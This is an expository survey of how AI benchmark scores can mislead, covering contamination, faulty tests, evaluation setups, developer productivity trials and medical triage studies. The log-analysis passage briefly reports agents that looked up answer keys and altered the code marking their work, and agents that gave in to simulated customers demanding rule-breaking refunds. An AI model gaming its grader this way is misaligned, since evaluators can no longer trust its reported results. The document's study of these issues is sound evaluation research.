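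Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, although they had tried to prevent this. They had asked about ten workers whether each photograph showed the labelled object, and had chosen new photographs whose agreement rates matched those of the old ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in this matching. With only ten judgements, a confusing photograph can get a high rate by luck, just as luck makes the best of 20 test scores too high. This probably happened more often with the new photographs, because they came from an unfiltered pool with many poor ones.

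When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph, average agreement was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in scores remained unexplained. Most of the drop occurred because the second test was harder than its makers intended, so a lower score on a repeated test does not by itself show that the first score was too high.

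The ranking stayed the same when the photographs changed, but the two tests had the same source and procedure. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers often revise their view of which method is best when they change or widen the experimental settings. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models often ranked quite differently on safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias. The benchmarks could all be right, because "bias" may cover several distinct things.

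The models' rankings on benchmarks of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, were often as similar as their rankings on two benchmarks of the same ability. A high rank on a reasoning benchmark may therefore show only that a model is strong in general, not that it is especially good at reasoning. The rankings on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, were closer to those on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues point out that the BBQ result is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

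### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

A shortcut can raise a model's score even when no test questions have leaked into its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a model on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a random image with pneumonia as more suspicious than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

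Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia and 20% of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, would have scored 0.861. A model could easily use this shortcut, since Zech and colleagues trained another model that correctly identified an image's source more than 99.9% of the time.

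Telling the two hospital systems apart does not help a model detect pneumonia when all the images come from one system. Tested on each system separately, the original model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images, much lower than its 0.931 on the two combined. Its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its score on either system alone. The model may therefore have read lungs about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai and NIH, and the 0.931 may have been misleading because it also reflected the model's ability to tell the two sources apart. However, Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the true score there could be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89.

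An experiment by Zech and colleagues supports this explanation. They assembled training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of the two sources. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model performed about as well in Indiana as on new images from its own sources. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one source, the model scored higher on images from its own sources but not in Indiana.

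Later studies of pneumonia in children found differences in both directions. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compares image classifiers on a public dataset from Guangzhou and on data from a hospital in Hainan. Their average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was up to 0.19 lower on the Hainan data. The Hainan diagnoses drew on tests for the microbe as well as on X-rays, so the labels may have differed along with the images. But in *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO’s standardized methodology*, a model did better on outside images than on images from its own source. Human readers had agreed more often about the outside images, which suggests that these were clearer cases.

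### New problems in school mathematics

By 2024 the best language models scored over 95% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. Models learn from text gathered across the internet, so their training data might have included these problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 similar problems that people wrote without help from any language model. They did not publish the problems at the time.

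They also checked more carefully than the ImageNet researchers that the new test was not harder. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two language models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. Models that were more likely to generate the old problems word for word also tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of 0.6, so memorisation was probably part of the cause. But even these models had learned some mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

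The leading models of the time scored almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Their developers may have kept the old problems out of the training data, or the models may have been able to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that showed no sign of a drop. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

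Finding test questions in a model's training data is not enough to show that its score is too high, because the model might have answered them correctly anyway. Such contamination raises a score most when the model has memorised answers it could not work out. *Measuring what Matters* judges GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised some scores. It is more doubtful about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

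### Contamination and faulty scoring in software tasks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it. It must write a fix that passes automatic tests it cannot see. OpenAI published this version in 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which makes scores too high and the other too low.

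The first problem is contamination. The tasks and their solutions are public, and many developers train models on code from the same projects. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Google's model did this for one task when given little more than its identification number. The questioning model had the answers and might have revealed some of them, but another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks.

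A model's ability to remember a fix does not show how much the memory helped it in a test. OpenAI has more direct evidence from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had such a setting. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If memory explains all of them, it added slightly more to GPT-5.2's score than the six points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

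The second reason is faulty tests. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One set required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one of these tasks, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, but the description given to the model mentioned only one.

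These two faults reinforce each other, because a model that has seen the original fix can supply a name that other models cannot know. If none of the roughly 82 faulty tasks could be solved without such knowledge, a perfect programmer who had never seen the benchmark would score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. Near the top of the table, a model that remembered more of the fixes could therefore outrank one that was better at programming, which would make the order unreliable.

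The research organisation Epoch AI runs its own evaluations, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels that benchmark as flawed. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks contained errors. Its scores for the same models rose significantly in February 2026, after it improved the software through which the models worked and let them use more text. Epoch also deletes each project's later history before a test, because a model could otherwise look up the human fix.

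OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding less contamination in it. In eight months, the top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited those tasks too. AI agents under human supervision classed 27.4% of them as broken, and software engineers, in a separate review, classed 34.1% that way. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Some of these tests were too lenient and could pass an incomplete fix. Engineers gave this as the most common fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could account for much of this, and good guesses or memory for the rest. A broken task can therefore make a score too high or too low, and removing all the broken ones could raise or lower it.

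### Whether an adapted setup is unfair help

A model's score also depends on its setup, the software that determines what the model sees, which tools it has and what it can remember. The setup matters a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that, to limit contamination, the organisation reports the best scores on its puzzle benchmarks only for tasks it has not published.

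ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
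| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Adapting the setup raised GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points. The model scored 98% on the adapted setup even at low reasoning effort, whereas its score on the standard setup depended heavily on how much it reasoned.

The argument against the adapted setup is that it does part of the task for the model. A player who has to rely on a few notes needs more skill in deciding what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general human-level ability should solve the games under the standard conditions. A common setup also allows a direct comparison between companies' models. If each company uses its own setup, the result measures the model and the company's software together.

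But the standard setup also puts the model at a disadvantage, because it loses whatever it did not write down, while a human player remembers what she was thinking one move earlier. The adapted setup restores some of that memory without giving any hints about the games. Under it, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. The company's customers can also use such memory features, so a test without them is harder than the conditions in which those customers would use the model.

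The adapted score is therefore better evidence of whether the model can work out unfamiliar games. A score of 99.9% would be hard to explain if the model lacked that ability, while 62.7% could reflect poor notes. The standard score is better evidence of how well a model manages with little support, so ARC Prize now reports both. Neither score shows how the model would perform outside the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals.

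Giving a model help beyond memory is harder to justify. ARC Prize also let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own programs, such as a maze solver. It attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such tools. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says its own setup raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. Such a comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games and the developers did not adjust the setup to those games.

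### Right once and right every time

A test can also be favourable because it requires only one success. On the 544 elementary tasks of Humanity's First Exam, the five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also applied a stricter rule. A model gets full credit for a group of four similar versions only if it answers every version correctly on each of four tries, a total of 16 correct answers. Under this rule, the same five models averaged 86%.

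The drop is smaller than it would be if mistakes were random. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If all its mistakes were in a few groups where it got every answer wrong, it would score 97% under both rules. The actual result lies between these, so the mistakes are partly concentrated on particular tasks. A firm can therefore find some of these tasks in advance and send them to a person.

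A single wrong answer also lowers the score sharply under the strict rule. Kelly and colleagues used the six runs of each version to calculate the chance that four runs picked at random would all be correct. One wrong answer in six lowers this chance from 100% to 33%, since only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs exclude the mistake. If the model answers the other three versions correctly every time, the whole group also scores 33%, even though 23 of the 24 answers were right.

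People would not score 100% under such a rule either. Four people each tried one version from every group, and all four were right on 86 of the 136 groups, or 63%. This is not directly comparable with the models' 86%, because the four people may have different weaknesses, whereas each model's score combines only its own answers. Individually, the people were right 90.8% of the time. The researchers had already removed tasks that more than one of the four got wrong, so that figure somewhat overstates human accuracy on the original collection.

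Which score to use depends on how mistakes are caught. Someone who asks a model to read one chart and checks the chart herself can rely on the single-try score. A firm that has a model read thousands of charts unsupervised needs a score closer to the strict one, especially since 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these tasks than with text and symbols.

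The exam also shows how much work it takes to avoid faulty questions. After removing the tasks that people found difficult, Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups left. They then discarded 115, or 46%, because of ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong answers in the key, or similar problems. Otherwise, faulty questions would have caused many of the failures. They also keep about 80% of the final tasks private.

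### How common these weaknesses are

Few benchmark developers check thoroughly for such problems. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or gave a margin of error when comparing models. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, a comparison an evaluator would need to tell whether a test is favourable.

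Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete tasks from real work. Another 27.0% took at least some of their questions from convenient sources, which can accidentally make a test easier. For instance, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model could do well on the exam and then struggle with the larger numbers in a company's accounts.

The percentages are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. They also exclude benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test. *Measuring what Matters* shows that readers of these papers often lack the information to judge how far a score applies, not that the scores are wrong.

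For AI agents, some of the missing information is in the logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which reading the logs showed that a score was misleading. Some agents had found the answers on blogs or in the published benchmark, and others had altered the code that marked their work. Bengio and colleagues report that exploiting loopholes in this way has become more common. In other cases the score was too low because a tool failed, the agent refused the task, or faulty marking rejected good work. One marking fault lowered a model's result on a set of software tasks by 16%.

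Kirgis and colleagues then examined a benchmark in which agents act as customer service staff for an airline. An agent passed a task only if it succeeded on all five attempts, and 13 agents averaged 20.8%. Using the logs, the researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. For example, some expected answers broke the airline's own policy, and some simulated customers had ambiguous instructions. Without the faulty tasks, the average was 40.0%. The agents therefore passed about 1.6% of the faulty tasks.

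This correction may slightly overstate the agents' performance. The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were more likely to find faults that lowered the score than faults that raised it. If they wrongly classed a few difficult tasks as faulty, removing them would also have inflated the score. They checked each task by hand, which reduces this risk.

In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules, for instance by giving an improper refund. The logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were similar. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones would therefore find a large difference between the two models.

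Giving full marks to an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route is reasonable if the same route would be open at work. A programmer who finds a published fix online, for example, has still solved the customer's problem. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that any success deserves full marks because only results matter, but this is not reasonable when the agent found the answer key, since real customers' problems do not come with one. The final score is the same in both cases, so an evaluator needs the log to tell them apart.

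Logs can run to millions of words, so researchers use language models to search them, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the original task, and they recommend checking a sample by hand.

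## Benchmark scores compared with results in real work

A stricter version of a benchmark can show that the original score was too high, but not how well the score predicts real work. To learn that, researchers have to compare the score with an outcome outside the test, such as whether a software project accepts the code or whether a patient chooses the right kind of care. The comparison is easiest to interpret when only one thing changes. If the tasks, the model and the judge all differ, a gap could come from any of them.

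### Code that passes its tests but not review

In March 2026, METR published a study that changed only how solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks were judged. The benchmark relies on automatic tests, but a software project normally accepts a change only after a maintainer, one of the programmers responsible for the project, has reviewed it. METR asked four maintainers, from three of the projects that supplied the tasks, to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the tasks and say whether they would accept each one. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI, although they may sometimes have guessed.

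The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore counted 68% as 100%, so a raw acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

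The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's margin of error does not include this uncertainty. METR's two gaps together imply that the maintainers accepted about 23% of the models' attempts, if every failed test counts as a rejection. The adjusted gap could therefore be anywhere between 16 and 30 points. The human changes also had an advantage, because they were finished work that had already been through review, whereas the models had submitted first drafts.

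Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others solved the problem but broke something else, and some passed the tests without solving the problem at all. In a summary quoted in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to such basic failures. A programmer can often fix bad style in minutes, but the fault in a change that only appears to work may go unnoticed until it causes trouble.

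The reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 4 Opus had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only on quality, whereas the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models, but its automatic score was close to Sonnet 4.5's, so a firm comparing the two by that score would not have seen the difference.

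METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, METR reviewed 31 such changes for 27 tasks and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one task. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, but only among tasks that models often failed. OpenAI explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. If the tests rejected more good work than METR's small check suggests, the gap between the score and the maintainers' judgement would be narrower.

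The review also differed from ordinary practice. Maintainers had to judge old problems without the automatic checks they normally run. They also ignored missing tests, which helped the models. The biggest difference was that the models had no chance to revise, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The result applies to uncorrected first attempts, and on that reading a score of 60% does not mean that a model can deal with 60% of a project's problems by itself.

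### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The automatic scores rose faster than acceptance by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). METR calls this weak evidence that practical ability was improving more slowly than the benchmark suggested. The difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. It also varies by project, and for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, acceptance rose faster than the automatic score.

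METR's chart covers only five models, too few to show whether progress in practical programming has stopped, slowed or continued since early 2025. Some readers concluded that it had stopped, and a flat line does fit the acceptance rates about as well as a gentle rise. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model would have an even chance of completing to the maintainers' satisfaction. In order of release, the estimates were 2, 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes. Without the second 2, which is GPT-5's, the models appear to improve slowly, with the newest performing best.

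None of the models was newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Many programmers noticed a jump in performance soon afterwards. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as "an inflection point" that opened up much harder coding problems. His view is an impression from use, and programmers had also been enthusiastic about the earlier models that METR's maintainers marked down.

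Joel Becker, one of the researchers on the maintainer study, expects such gaps to close quickly. According to The Decoder, he argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall does not last long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the automatic tests on 50-minute tasks, while the equivalent task length for meeting the maintainers' standard was 8 minutes. At Becker's rate, models would have an even chance of meeting that standard on 50-minute tasks in about 8 to 16 months. This assumes that acceptance improves as fast as the test results, which the trend data neither confirm nor rule out. Even if it does, the test results will also have improved, so the benchmark could continue to overstate performance while the models become much more useful.

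The closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and the others get partial or full marks for quality. Automatic tests and language models mark the solutions, so no maintainer reviews them individually.

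Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50. A reader could therefore think that the model hardly ever writes acceptable code or that the problem is almost solved, depending on which of these scores they see.

FrontierCode gives the models a short guide to each project's rules on testing and style, which METR's study did not. The guide was not enough to make the models' solutions to the harder tasks acceptable. But the two studies also used different tasks, so the results do not establish whether the gap has shrunk. FrontierCode also has no human baseline, and human programmers might score well below 100% on it too, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the code that their own projects had accepted.

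One of its examples is borderline. Opus 4.8 was asked to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. It used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output is the same, but the code could go wrong if somebody later changes the function. Under the written rules, this is a reason to reject the whole change. A maintainer talking to a colleague might just ask for a correction, which would take a minute.

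### Developers' speed with and without AI

Most programmers use a model as a tool, so they need to know whether they finish sooner with it, and its score when working alone is only indirectly relevant. In one laboratory experiment, developers with AI help were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that this task is unlike most software work and that models have probably seen many similar programs in training, both of which made the test favourable to AI.

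Their own trial used real tasks. Sixteen experienced developers listed work they wanted to do on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Both groups of tasks therefore involved the same developers and projects, and nobody could redefine a task after learning whether AI was allowed. When it was, most developers used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

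Developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks when they could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought they had saved 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. At the time, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified unaided.

These results are compatible because failed attempts take time. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and asking a model to do it and checking the answer takes half an hour. If the model succeeds 45% of the time, and the developer does the task by hand when it fails, the average is 63 minutes (30 + 0.55 × 60). The model would have to succeed more than 50% of the time to save the developer any time on average. In the trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

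The study's conditions also favoured working without AI. The developers knew their projects well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards that depended largely on unwritten knowledge. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might have saved a lot of time even when the study was done.

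The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The developers had newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
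| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates show a time saving, though neither rules out zero. METR thinks they are probably too low, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that AI would help most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people.

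In a hypothetical case, AI saves developers 4% of their time on the tasks they submit and 50% on those they hold back, which would take up 30% of their time without AI. The overall saving is then 18%, but a study of the submitted tasks would find only 4%. In a separate analysis of METR's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all submitted tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports METR's explanation, since developers would have expected AI to shorten the tasks they held back even more. TFD also estimated a speed-up of 25% for the developer who gained most, but the highest of many estimates is usually partly due to chance.

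Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the gain. In a progress report, METR (2026) says that more recent models speed developers up materially and that this way of running a trial has become unreliable. The method worked best when AI was not yet useful enough for people to mind working without it.

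Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's impressions, which were badly wrong in the first trial. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the difference AI made to them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an attractive chart of minor results.

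Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was also far from random.

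Counting output has a different weakness, because more lines of code do not always mean more work done. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, if a line of code is still worth what it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In the first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, but took longer to finish.

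### Medical advice from a model and through a person

The difference between a model alone and a person using it has also appeared in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025), 1,298 people in Britain acted out medical scenarios, one of which involved a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, while a control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

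The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The cases, models and marking were therefore the same in both tests, and the difference was whether a member of the public used the model to reach an answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition, working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentions one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
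| Recommends the right level of care, working alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. Guessing the level of care would have been right 20% of the time.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the information the model needed. Participants supplied more later in only seven of those. The models also gave different advice in response to similar descriptions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

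Even more information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' answers. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, roughly twice as often as participants included one in their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Participants also listed only 1.33 conditions on average, which gave them fewer chances to include a correct one.

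The gap is much narrower for choosing the right level of care, which probably matters more to a sick person than naming the disease. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, and for Llama 3 the difference between the model alone and people using it was not statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a gap in naming conditions than in choosing the level of care.

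Two common kinds of test failed to predict these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. Some models scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of their users succeeded, and benchmark scores were largely unrelated to users' success rates. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models acting as patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their results were also unusually uniform, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

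The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to play a part, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more carefully or less carefully. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Current models are far better, and they might ask better questions and put the most urgent possibility first. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users will do better too, and only another trial with people could settle that.

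### Reading a strong result on simulated cases

*Building Medical Superintelligence*, published by Microsoft AI in October 2026, reports a much more favourable comparison from a study the company published in *Science*. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

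An exam question supplies all the relevant facts, but in the simulation the system had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. The physicians faced the same kind of task, so the result is good evidence that the system is better than they are at working towards a diagnosis from accurate answers. The system also led on the second set of cases, by 33 points rather than 47, which makes it less likely that its advantage is confined to rare diseases.

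The patient is the main thing missing from a simulation based on written cases. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or get worse while waiting for a test result. A doctor may also have to examine a frightened child or persuade someone to go to hospital. Even a correct diagnosis does not guarantee the right treatment. However, a generalist could in practice call in a specialist for a very hard case, so the 36% understates what a hospital could do.

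How much these omissions matter depends on the intended use. If a doctor examines the patient and enters the findings, the simulation covers much of what the system would do. If patients consult the system by themselves, the trial by Bean and colleagues gives a reason for caution, since the models they tested lost much of their accuracy in conversation. A trial of either arrangement would have to measure what happened to the patients, including any harm from unnecessary tests.

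Doctors using a model can also perform worse than the model alone. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance were no better at reading chest X-rays than those without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. In another, physicians using a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than unassisted physicians, and the model alone again did better. These studies involved earlier systems, but they show that giving an expert an accurate tool does not guarantee accurate decisions.

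### A warning system for sepsis

Epic, a maker of hospital record software, supplied a widely used model that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had performed well in internal validation. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that in an outside validation published by Wong and colleagues in 2021, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of patients.

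If 7% of patients had sepsis, these figures would mean that about one alert in eight was correct. Staff relying only on the alerts would have checked many patients without sepsis and missed most of those who had it. The two validations used the same model but different patients, hospitals and evaluators, so the figures alone cannot show why the results differed. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. That should help with differences between hospitals, but each hospital would still need to check the retrained model on new patients.

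Mondal and Bhardwaj present the sepsis model as one of 28 cases in which systems did well on standard measures but did worse than expected in real use. The cases come from healthcare, education, software and law, so the problem is not limited to one field. But they cannot show how common the problem is, because they leave out the systems that worked as expected.

### Scores that were too low or about right

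A test can also make a system look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's health tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The test used 60 written cases in 16 variations each. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, note that only four of the cases counted as clear emergencies, so the 52% is 33 of 64 answers. The tool had to choose a letter from A to D and could not ask questions.

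The researchers first tried the format on other models with 17 new cases, one of them a serious asthma attack. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose a letter, it never chose the emergency department in 25 attempts. When it could answer in its own words, it recommended emergency care all 25 times. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when choosing a letter and in all 25 when using its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. So for some models, requiring a letter hid an ability that would have helped a user.

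A more faithful repeat, with the original 60 cases and six models, gave different results. The models were right 81.8% of the time with the original format, 78.7% when they answered a patient's message freely, and 84.4% when they read the patient's message and chose a lettered answer. Keeping the original wording but removing the restrictions on the answer changed the average by less than a point, although the exam format had made a huge difference to one case.

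On the four emergencies, the models fell short in 17% of answers with the original format and in 50% when they answered freely. Every free answer that fell short told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The marking scale had no same-day option, so these answers counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Many answers also told the patient to check something, such as their blood sugar, and to go to hospital if the result was bad. In a real conversation the patient could report back, but the test ended after one message.

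The safety of such advice depends on people carrying out the check, which could not be observed because no patients took part. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a doctor to assess 23 of the free answers, chosen to include difficult ones. The doctor considered 20 of them safe but not the other three, so a misleading failure rate can still include real failures.

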